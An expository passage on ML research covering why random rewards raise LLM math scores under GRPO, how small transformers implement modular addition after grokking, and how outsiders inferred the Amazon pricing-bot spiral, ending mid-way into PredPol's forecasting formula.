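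Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, prove a more general result. If the rewards are independent of the answers and nobody uses the correct answers to guide or stop training, the correct answers have no effect on the probability of any course of training. The model therefore can't learn from random rewards which answers are right. Any improvement has to come from abilities the model already has, from the prompts, or from the way the algorithm and chance strengthen some habits over others.

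### The derivation from clipping

The calculation above leaves out clipping. With the usual cap of 20%, GRPO takes the smaller of rA and the same product with r limited to the range from 0.8 to 1.2 for each token. If A is positive and r is above 1.2, the smaller number is constant, so the gradient is zero. The same happens if A is negative and r is below 0.8. In all other cases the gradient is A∇r.

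Let μ be the average of A when all its negative values count as zero. Since A averages zero, its negative values contribute −μ. Averaging over the coin flips gives

- +μ∇r when r is below 0.8, because only positive advantages still count,
- 0 when r is between 0.8 and 1.2,
- −μ∇r when r is above 1.2, because only negative advantages still count.

So, on average, random rewards do push a token's probability back towards its value when the model wrote the answer. Since r starts at 1, this push can't begin until the second of the eight updates that Shao and colleagues made on each batch of answers.

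They attribute the preference for some tokens to the width of the range that clipping permits. A token with probability 0.02 has an upper limit of 0.024, and above that limit the average update lowers its probability. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so clipping can only push it upward. Training should therefore favour tokens that the model already gives high probability.

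Clipping also pushes the rare token upward if its probability falls below 0.016, so this example does not fully settle the direction of the net push. But if the logarithm of the token's probability drifts up and down equally often, it reaches the upper limit sooner, since log 1.2 is 0.18 and log 0.8 is −0.22. The push is also stronger there, because ∇r is proportional to r. The net push is then downward, as the argument requires.

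Reinforcing a model's existing habits helps only if those habits tend to produce correct answers. Before training, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it predicted the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of both kinds of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain.

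Shao and colleagues also tested the habit directly. When they made the untrained model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. One OLMo model wrote code in 98% of its answers but did better without it. Clipping would therefore act on every model but help only a few, which fits the failures in other model families.

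### Training without clipping

The derivation implies that the effect should disappear without clipping. Shao and colleagues tested this by deleting clipping from the code, or by changing either of two batch sizes so that the model made only one update per batch of answers and r stayed at 1. In the comparison they plotted, the average probability of the tokens the model wrote rose with clipping and stayed roughly constant without it, as the algebra requires. Accuracy also did not improve on average without clipping.

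When the code had no clipping, individual runs varied widely between random seeds, and some reached high scores. The runs with changed batch sizes were stable and flat, but they had only an eighth as many updates, so they may have trained too little.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms on the same model. RLoo and REBEL, two methods designed to follow the true gradient, left the model's accuracy flat under random rewards. PPO and GRPO changed it considerably, but GRPO raised it with one seed and lowered it with another. They then reduced the problem to a choice between two options with equal average rewards. GRPO drifted towards whichever option was more probable at the start, while plain gradient training did not. This is good evidence that GRPO has a bias that does not depend on language or reasoning. However, a bias in a fixed direction doesn't explain why accuracy rose in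 one run and fell in another.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the clipping experiment with Shao and colleagues' main settings and found almost the opposite. Accuracy sometimes fell with clipping and often rose without it. The runs that improved levelled off at about 70%, whether the clipping cap was 10%, 15% or 20%. The cap affected only about 0.1% of tokens.

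Chen and colleagues also calculated how large the effect of the upper cap can be. For these settings, the unclipped part of the objective is on average at least 17 times as large as the cap's correction. They conclude that the correction is too small to act as a learning signal.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the ratio alone, because both numbers are averages of absolute size. Under random rewards the large part is noise that averages to zero, while the correction may have a consistent direction. Over many updates a consistent part outgrows noise, as with the rounding errors in attention. If the correction were a seventeenth of the noise and always pointed the same way, its total would match the accumulated noise after 17², or 289, updates, and the original run had about 2,400. But the correction could also be much smaller than the bound allows, or partly cancel itself, so this estimate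 doesn't show that clipping explains the improvement. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence against that explanation than the ratio is.

Shao and colleagues first offered their explanation as a conjecture, but in the abstract they revised in February 2026, they present it as the reason for the gains.

### An entropy formula that dropped the wrong terms

Chen and colleagues found that clipping does have a clear effect on entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs:

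H = −Σ p log p.

Two equally likely options have an entropy of 0.693. The entropy falls to 0.325 if their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and to 0 if one option is certain.

A formula from earlier work says how one update changes entropy. To first order, the change is proportional to

−Cov(log π, A),

where π is the probability of an answer and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely answers tend to have high advantages. The model then concentrates on those answers and its entropy falls. Under random rewards, A is independent of π, so the covariance is zero and entropy should not change. In Chen and colleagues' experiments it fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

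The formula fails here because its derivation left out clipping and the terms of second order in the step size. Their effects are normally much smaller than the first-order term, but random rewards make that term exactly zero, so these effects determine the result.

A choice between two options shows what the second-order terms do. Let one option have probability β and log-odds ℓ = log(β/(1 − β)), and suppose random rewards move ℓ up or down by δ equally often. The first-order changes in entropy cancel. Half of δ² times the second derivative remains:

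average change in H ≈ −½δ²β(1 − β)[1 + (1 − 2β)ℓ].

With δ = 0.5 and two equally likely options, the average entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.663. If the more likely option has probability β = 0.9, the bracket is negative and the average entropy rises from 0.325 to 0.333. The sign changes at about β = 0.824.

Chen and colleagues derive the same bracketed expression for two options, and a more general version for whole answers. They estimated the general version for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 training questions. It had the sign that makes entropy rise for 358 of them, which is consistent with the runs without clipping. By the same reasoning, an average gradient of zero guarantees only that average accuracy stays the same to first order, so the argument that random rewards should do nothing is also an approximation.

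*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) restores the clipping terms, two of which remain under random rewards. The upper cap limits how much more likely rewarded tokens can become, which mostly holds back unlikely tokens and so lowers entropy. The lower cap raises entropy by limiting how much less likely penalised tokens can become. The direction of these effects depends on a few tokens having most of the probability, as they do in pre-trained language models. Park and colleagues found that random rewards lowered entropy in the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, and they attribute the improvement in accuracy to this.

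Chen and colleagues' experiments contradict that last step. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems from past AIME contests, entropy fell but accuracy drifted without lasting improvement, and some runs got worse. Without clipping, accuracy and entropy sometimes rose together. The derivation gets the direction of the entropy change right, but falling entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for accuracy to improve.

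The original clipping account has the same weakness. It correctly predicted that likely tokens would become more likely, but accuracy can rise without clipping. Predicting the direction of an intermediate change correctly doesn't show that the change causes the final result. Showing that requires removing the supposed cause and checking whether the gain disappears, and two groups did this and disagreed.

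### Memorised questions and low starting scores

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for the cause in the test instead of the algorithm. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. On a test released after the model, it completed none of the problems. The group concluded that MATH-500 was in Qwen's pre-training data and that random rewards help the model recall the answers.

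The gains do shrink on tests the model has memorised less. It could complete 20% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, and random rewards raised its score there by 10.2 points. It could complete none from the 2025 AIME, where Shao and colleagues found that all rewards except correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. However, each AIME has only 30 questions, and a new contest may also suit the model's habits less well.

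Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions, so that the model could not have memorised the test problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly made the model worse. These results fit the memorisation account well, but long arithmetic expressions are a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, so a habit that helps on MATH-500 may not help with them. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memorisation account with an analysis of the model's internal computation.

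Chen and colleagues object to the memorisation explanation because random rewards also improved two models they present as uncontaminated, QwQ-32B and a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not show similar gains. But QwQ comes from the same developers as Qwen, and Chen and colleagues also write that the Llama model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500. These two models are therefore weak evidence against memorisation.

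Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the results in seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised test results. In most of the papers, the untrained model's reported score was well below what it achieves with suitable prompts, sampling settings and answer checking. In several, the trained model did worse than the properly tested untrained one. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, a fixed wrapper of text around each question, sharply reduced the accuracy of Qwen's base models. Much of the apparent gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the level it had reached without the template.

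This makes the 21.4 points less impressive as a gain in ability, but it doesn't explain how random rewards could teach a model to handle a template.

### Two models, the same answers and the same coin flips

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that are already strong at the task. *Mirage or Method?* also finds that odd results like this depend on how well the model could already do the task.

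Chen and colleagues support this by calculating how much reward the correct answers in a group lose when coin flips replace correct rewards. If n of 16 answers are right, the average loss is n(16 − n)/16. That is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are, so random rewards do less damage to a stronger model.

But n(16 − n)/16 is also the whole signal that the correct answers would have received from correct rewards. Random rewards lose all of it on average, and a strong model loses less only because it had less to gain. The formula also gives 1.75 when only two answers are right. Another theorem shows that in strong models, less of the loss comes from groups where most of the errors are rewards for wrong answers. This may help explain why their training is steadier, but it doesn't explain why accuracy goes up.

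Mao and colleagues tested whether the mix of right and wrong answers determines the outcome. They took two saved copies of the model OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage, which used more carefully selected data. Each copy generated a set of answers to arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both copies on both sets, with identical random rewards, in 16 paired runs.

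| Author of the answers | Copy in training | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later copy | Earlier copy | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later copy | Later copy | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later copy gained more from either set, so the answers and rewards can't explain the whole result. The problems were synthetic, which is also evidence that memorised test questions don't fully explain it.

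In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model evidently doesn't need to work on real problems to improve, which suggests that training strengthens a general way of answering. Mao and colleagues accept that training may simply make the model produce correct answers more reliably.

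The best runs overstate the usual gain, though. When the later copy wrote fresh answers throughout training, it gained 26.8 points on average, but four of the eight runs accounted for most of that. Among 12 copies from the same stage of pre-training, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and only three copies gained more than 10 points on average. With so much variation, comparing a few runs can easily lead to the wrong conclusion.

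### Observations that separate the accounts

Each account implies a result that the others don't require, and researchers have checked most of these at least once.

| Proposed cause | What should happen if it is the whole cause | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | No gain without clipping | Shao and colleagues: none on average; Chen and colleagues: frequent gains |
| Memorised test questions | No gain on new problems | Wu and colleagues: no reliable gain; Mao and colleagues: large gains in some runs |
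| Falling entropy | Gain only when entropy falls | Chen and colleagues: gains with rising entropy as well |
| Fewer wrong answers rewarded by chance | Same result from the same answers and rewards | Mao and colleagues: the later copy gained more |
| Starting score too low | No gain over a properly tested model | Wu and colleagues: much of Qwen's gain disappears |

None of the five explanations covers all the results alone, but several could contribute. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, still calls the question open, because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

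A decisive experiment would use one model, the prompt that gets the untrained model's best performance, and newly written problems like those in MATH-500. It would run many random seeds both with and without clipping. An average gain that appeared only with clipping would support Shao and colleagues. If the average gain stayed near zero while individual runs varied widely, most of the remaining effect would be chance. An equal gain in both conditions would mean that the derivation has to start from something other than clipping, perhaps the second-order terms that the first calculation left out.

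## Recovering a trained network's algorithm from its weights

All the explanations of random rewards start from the training rule. An investigator can also start from a finished network and work out the calculation performed by its weights, the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs. The best-known example explains an anomaly in small transformers that learn arithmetic tables.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained such networks on part of a table and tested them on the rest. One table contained division modulo 97. Arithmetic modulo 97 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 97, so 90 + 10 is 3. Each number was a separate token, and the network had no information about which numbers are next to each other.

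The network trained on half of the table and got almost every training example right within 1,000 steps. It hardly improved on the other half until step 100,000, and it needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of those examples right. Power and colleagues called this late success grokking. The loss on the unseen examples rose between about step 100 and about step 100,000 before falling again, so an engineer reading the log during that time would have had good reason to stop the run.

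Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and in models other than transformers. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression. The advantage of arithmetic is that an investigator knows the right answers and can recognise a method for computing them.

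### Waves in a small transformer

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. They trained it with weight decay on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using the whole training set at every step. The network soon fitted the training sums, and after about 10,000 steps it also succeeded on the others.

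They began with the embedding, the table that turns each number into a list of 128 features. A Fourier transform rewrites a column of this table as a sum of waves, where a wave of frequency k completes k cycles as the number runs from 0 to 113. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size. Later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

A wave of frequency k places the number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the embedding holds the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding these angles is equivalent to adding the numbers modulo 113. With k = 1, for example, the numbers 100 and 50 are at 100/113 and 50/113 of a full turn. These angles add up to one full turn plus 37/113 of another, which is the position of 37, and 100 + 50 is 37 modulo 113.

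The network has only the coordinates, so it needs the trigonometric identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

These contain products, which attention can supply. The attention weight on a is about 0.5 plus a multiple of the difference between a wave in a and the same wave in b. The network multiplies this weight by the token's values, which are waves too. The results go to 512 neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs it if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Finally, the last weights combine the neurons' outputs into a score for each candidate answer c:

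cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c)).

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network adds up the cosines for its five frequencies and outputs the candidate with the highest total.

### Why the network needs several frequencies

In principle one frequency would be enough. With k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the numbers next to it score cos(2π/113) = 0.9985, a margin of about 0.0015. Changing the frequency doesn't widen the margin, because 113 is prime and another k only rearranges the same 113 scores. With k = 14, the highest-scoring wrong answers are the numbers 8 away from the right one, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full turn of 113.

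Adding a second frequency removes these rivals. At a distance of 8, the frequency-35 wave is almost half a turn out of phase and scores −0.990, which nearly cancels the 0.998 from frequency 14. The strongest rivals are now 16 away, where both waves are still high. The lead grows as follows when all waves are weighted equally.

| Frequencies | Distance of the strongest rivals | Lead of the right answer |
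|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8 | 0.0015 |
| 14, 35 | 16 | 0.045 |
| 14, 35, 41 | 55 | 0.67 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 | 16 | 0.76 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 16 | 2.41 |

With all five, the right answer leads its immediate neighbours by 6.97.

The size of the lead matters because softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For the right answer to be 1,000 times as probable as the next most likely answer, its score must be higher by the natural log of 1,000, or about 6.9. A single wave would need a height of about 4,500 to produce that lead, but five waves need only about 2.9 each. Weight decay keeps shrinking the parameters, so a solution with several moderate waves is much easier to maintain.

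### Testing the recovered algorithm

The identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) requires the two products to have coefficients of the same size and opposite sign. Nanda and colleagues measured the combination of neurons that the last weights use for the cosine at frequency 14, and found coefficients of 44.6 for the product of cosines and −43.6 for the product of sines. For each of the ten combinations (a cosine and a sine per frequency), a single wave in a + b explained between 93% and 98% of the variation.

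They then found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing all frequencies except those five lowered it by 70%. Replacing the scores with a fitted sum of five cosines lowered the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. When they removed the ten combinations and kept everything else the neurons computed, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

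These interventions show that the waves are both necessary and sufficient for this network's answers, so the correlation between neurons and waves is not a by-product of some other method. They don't explain why training found this method. Testing one network also doesn't establish whether others use it, so Nanda and colleagues trained four more from different random starts. Each used the same identities with its own set of three or four frequencies.

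### Measures that change before the test loss

Once they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much of it was already present in copies of the network saved during training. They defined two progress measures, which track the growth of a mechanism during training. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies (and a constant) are kept in the output scores. The excluded loss is the loss on the training sums when those five frequencies are removed. Removing them hardly affects a memorised table, which is spread over all frequencies, but it raises the loss of a network that relies on those waves.

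| Steps | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400: memorising | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400: waves form | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000: clean-up | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

During the 8,000 steps in which training and test loss were flat, the network was gradually moving from its memorised table to the waves. It still failed on new sums because the memorised part interfered. Restricting the network to its five frequencies improved its accuracy before it had grokked. Its accuracy on new sums rose suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised part.

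An ordinary training log would have contained one sign of this, since many teams record the size of the parameters, and the sum of the squared weights also fell during the plateau. But that value can fall for many reasons, and without the recovered algorithm nobody could have connected its fall with success on unseen addition problems.

Investigators can define these measures only after taking the finished network apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, notes that this is typical of progress measures and that grokking is their most complete demonstration. Nanda and colleagues mention a version that needs less hindsight, which calculates the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and takes the largest, but investigators must still suspect beforehand that the solution consists of waves. The group also concedes that the measures can't predict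 when the test loss will drop.

A memorised table needs more weight for each additional training example, while the waves need the same weight for any number of examples. Weight decay should therefore favour the waves once there is enough training data. With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network had not grokked after 40,000 steps. With 30% to 50% it grokked, and from 60% upwards it succeeded on unseen sums without delay. The survey reports that a similar account also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network returns to memorising when training continues on too few examples.

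Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking in networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation, and the excluded loss did not rise. Yet Power and colleagues saw grokking in their million-step runs, which used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues speculate that instabilities in optimizers such as Adam can push a network towards simpler solutions, as regularisation does. Their own 40,000-step runs may also have been too short for grokking to appear.

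### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues found variants of their algorithm in every successful network they trained with weight decay, including networks with two layers and networks trained on other moduli. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found networks that seemed to use a different algorithm. They called the original method the clock, because it adds angles as the hand of a clock does, and compared two transformers that added modulo 59. One had normal attention, and the other had constant attention weights, so its attention could not multiply its inputs together.

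The network with constant attention can only add the two embeddings. Their midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The second factor points in the direction of half the angle that the network needs, but the first factor can be negative and turn it around. Absolute values solve both problems. They remove the sign, and |cos t| − |sin t| equals cos(2t) to within about 0.17, so the difference roughly doubles the angle. Neurons that cut off negative inputs can easily compute absolute values. The score for candidate c becomes approximately

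|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

Zhong and colleagues named this method the pizza, because the midpoints lie inside the circle and the network has to find the slice that contains them. Unlike the clock, it works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a clock face, for example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although their sums are different. The factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| is 0 for such pairs, and near 0 for pairs that are almost opposite.

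The two algorithms can be told apart because only the pizza's score for the right answer should depend on a − b. The score clearly depended on a − b in the network with constant attention, but largely did not in the other network. When the group kept only one circle of the constant-attention network's embedding, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. That single circle gave the right answer for only 32.8% of the pairs. Three circles together reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the next.

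The group then mixed constant and normal attention in varying proportions. As the share of normal attention rose, the networks switched fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm. Wider networks switched at a larger share.

Another result limits how widely both accounts apply. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly had embeddings that passed the group's test for circles, and only 6% of the four-layer ones did. An embedding fails the test if its main components mix two frequencies, so many of the other networks may still use waves. But some embeddings looked like lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work to analyze.

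### Are they two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between clock and pizza networks. They downloaded one of each that Zhong and colleagues had published and examined the inputs to all neurons that shared a frequency. In both networks, these inputs formed the same flat disc, the shape that comes from adding two points on a circle. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of numbers, a and b, activated each neuron most. The results for normal and constant attention were almost indistinguishable, and neurons usually responded most strongly when a and b were close together. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not occur naturally.

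Their theorem supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because it assumes that the input to each neuron is a wave in a plus a wave in b. In a clock, attention multiplies the waves before they reach the neurons, so the assumption rules out clocks from the start. The disc in the published clock network is better evidence because it was measured directly. It also doesn't contradict what Zhong and colleagues measured at the output. Two networks can have nearly the same neuron inputs and still differ in how strongly their final scores depend on a − b, if later weights compensate for the weak pairs.

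The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed may use a mixture of algorithms. Only two of its four attention heads multiply waves, one at frequency 35 and the other at 52, while the other two just scale up the embedding. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must then arise mainly in the neurons, as they do in the pizza algorithm.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes a description that covers clocks, pizzas and networks without attention. It generalises the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer down to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number is in both sets. A prime such as 113 can't be split into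 smaller factors like 7 and 13, but a wave can narrow down the answer in a similar way by giving high scores to a set of numbers that are close together on its circle. The right answer is where the sets for different frequencies overlap.

They also derive how many frequencies this takes. If a network picks m frequencies at random for a modulus n, the right answer leads every rival by more than δm with a probability of at least one half, provided that

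m > 2 log n / (log(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.1, four frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113, and 12 are enough for a modulus 10,000 times as large. In the experiments, the number of frequencies in clocks, pizzas and networks without attention grew in proportion to log n. This is a more demanding test than fitting waves to one network, because the formula implies a particular growth rate.

McCracken and colleagues fitted the first layer's neurons with a sum of two waves, while Nanda and colleagues needed products of waves. The two fits are compatible because Nanda and colleagues fitted the neurons' outputs, and cutting off the negative part of a sum of two waves creates products.

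The broad outline of how networks add is now settled. Successful small networks typically represent numbers by waves of a few frequencies, and they choose the right answer because all the waves peak there. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) treats this as the established computation and uses it to compare training methods. Networks trained with Adam on ordinary gradients needed 6.7 frequencies on average to keep 95% of their accuracy, while those trained with an alternative rule needed 9.3. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the same kind of neuron in a network that had learned a more complicated arithmetic task. The main open questions are whether clocks and pizzas count as one algorithm and what the networks without circles do.

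### Permutations and multiplication

Addition modulo n is one example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them and a way to undo each one. Another is the set of all ways to reorder five objects, combined by doing one reordering after the other. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the clock to every finite group. The extended algorithm represents each element as a matrix, chosen so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The score for candidate c is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix for "a, then b, then undo c", which is largest when c is correct. For addition, the matrices are rotations. The diagonal entries of a rotation by an angle t add up to 2cos(t), so the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the cosine used in the clock.

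*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) examined networks that had learned to combine reorderings and explained them differently. Many neurons gave nearly the same value for all members of a coset, a block of elements that differ only by members of a smaller group inside the large one. (In addition modulo 6, 1 and 4 form such a block.) For more than 99% of the neurons, the value varied less within a block than across the whole group, and usually it hardly varied within a block at all. According to McCracken and colleagues, the two studies trained their networks under identical conditions, so the disagreement is about how to explain the networks.

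A matrix formula can fit a network well even if the network doesn't use it. Any function on a finite group can be written with such matrices, just as any list of numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so a formula with enough terms will also fit a network that works with blocks. A good fit is informative only when the formula needs few terms, and even then researchers have to intervene on the network to show that it depends on them.

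An unsuitable choice of waves can also hide a simple algorithm. Earlier work had found that networks for modular multiplication used all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order in which the researchers had listed the numbers. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add their positions in this list, 2 + 3 = 5, and read off the fifth entry, 5, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplying numbers therefore amounts to adding their positions, as Power and colleagues had already pointed out, and with the numbers in this order the analysis again finds only a few frequencies.

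### Why training finds waves

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover waves just because they can solve the task. To explain why it does, an investigator has to examine the training rule. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for an attention-free network of 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. After training, each neuron's weights formed a wave of a single frequency, and the neurons together covered all 11 possible frequencies.

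To make the algebra manageable, the group had each neuron square its input instead of setting negative values to zero. They had good reason to think this harmless, because a normally trained network still got every sum right after the same replacement. When they used the cube instead, whose output changes sign with its input, accuracy fell to about 4%.

At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. If the weights are small, these frequencies grow independently. Each has a phase (where in its cycle the wave begins) of φ in the neuron's input weights and ψ in its output weights. Squaring a wave doubles its angle, so the output weights best match the squared wave when ψ = 2φ. Each frequency grows at a rate proportional to cos(2φ − ψ), and training also moves the phases towards ψ = 2φ.

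Once a frequency is aligned, it grows faster the larger it is. The neuron's output contains the input wave twice and the output wave once, so each slope is a product of two sizes, and a frequency of size x grows at a rate of roughly x². At that rate, two frequencies that start at sizes 1 and 0.8 reach 20 and 3.3 by time 0.95, so the larger goes from 25% bigger than the other to six times its size. The frequency with the best initial combination of size and phase therefore comes to dominate the neuron. He et al. compare this process to a lottery and prove that it happens in their simplified setting.

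The same algebra shows what the neurons compute together. If their phases are evenly spread, most unwanted terms cancel, and each frequency contributes

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b − c)) = ½cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼cos(w(2b − c)).

The network adds up each cosine over all frequencies, and the terms cancel except where the angle is 0. This leaves a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5, the network gives its highest score to 8 and lower scores to 6 and 10.

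He and colleagues also followed a run that grokked, in which the network trained on 75% of the pairs with strong weight decay. As in Nanda and colleagues' account, the network first memorised, and weight decay later removed the frequencies that had not become dominant. But total parameter size was still growing when the test loss fell sharply, whereas in the network that added modulo 113 it had been shrinking since memorisation ended. The order of events therefore varies between set-ups, so a team could not identify a network's phase from parameter size alone.

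Another derivation, *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, starts from the statistics of the training data and calculates which frequencies the largest gradient terms select. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends such proofs from addition to other groups. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) analyzes the plateau, when the features change but the loss does not.

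The proofs hold only under their assumptions about the network and its starting weights. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that training a network with just one neuron can produce weights that combine waves of more than one frequency, and that this remains true for several versions of the training rule.

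## Deployed systems reconstructed from outside: pricing and policing

The researchers who explained how neural networks do modular addition could read every weight. An outsider studying a company's pricing software or a police department's crime forecasts usually sees only the outputs, or at best a published description. The outsider can still guess the rule, write it as an equation and derive what the system would do next, but the guess may be wrong.

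### A book for $23,698,655.93

In April 2011, a member of Michael Eisen's biology laboratory looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54. There were also two new copies, one for $1,730,045.91 and the other, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*, for $2,198,177.95. The next day both prices were higher.

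Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he worked out the cause by dividing one price by the other. On the first day, the seller bordeebook charged 1.270589 times as much as the seller profnath, and the same ratio came back after both prices had risen. Once a day, profnath reset its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. One round therefore gives

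new price = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × old price ≈ 1.2684 × old price.

Ten rounds multiply the price by about 10.78. Starting from $2,198,177.95, the unrounded factor gives $23,698,697, which is $41 above the actual peak of $23,698,655.93. This match is closer than expected, since the rounding in 0.9983 alone allows an error of about $12,000. January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), citing CNN, reports that Eisen watched the prices from April 8 to 18, long enough for ten daily rounds.

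Prices spiral upwards whenever the product of the two factors is greater than 1. Because profnath undercut its rival so slightly, any markup above 0.17% by bordeebook would have made prices climb. Running the equation backwards gives a bordeebook price of about $135 some 41 rounds before Eisen's laboratory noticed it. This assumes that both sellers had used the same factors all along, and Eisen had no record of the earlier prices to check it against.

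Both programs followed simple pricing rules and did not have to learn anything. Eisen's formula kept matching new prices for a week. It also held after profnath's price dropped to $106.23 on April 19, when bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much.

The sellers' reasons are less certain. Eisen supposes that profnath owned a copy and wanted to be the cheapest. He thinks bordeebook probably had no copy and charged enough to buy one elsewhere if a customer ordered it. The prices can't confirm this. They also can't show whether bordeebook charged 1.270589 times profnath's price or 1.270589 times the lowest price of any other new copy, because the two rules give the same number when only two new copies are on sale. The equation doesn't explain the reset either, which presumably came from a person. A week later, The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*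 (2011) reported that bordeebook was asking $956.98 for a used copy and that profnath had stopped competing.

### Forecasts that feed on their own records

PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to police departments, published its algorithm, so outsiders could run it themselves. The algorithm treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. For each square on a map of the city, the predicted crime rate at time t is

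μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

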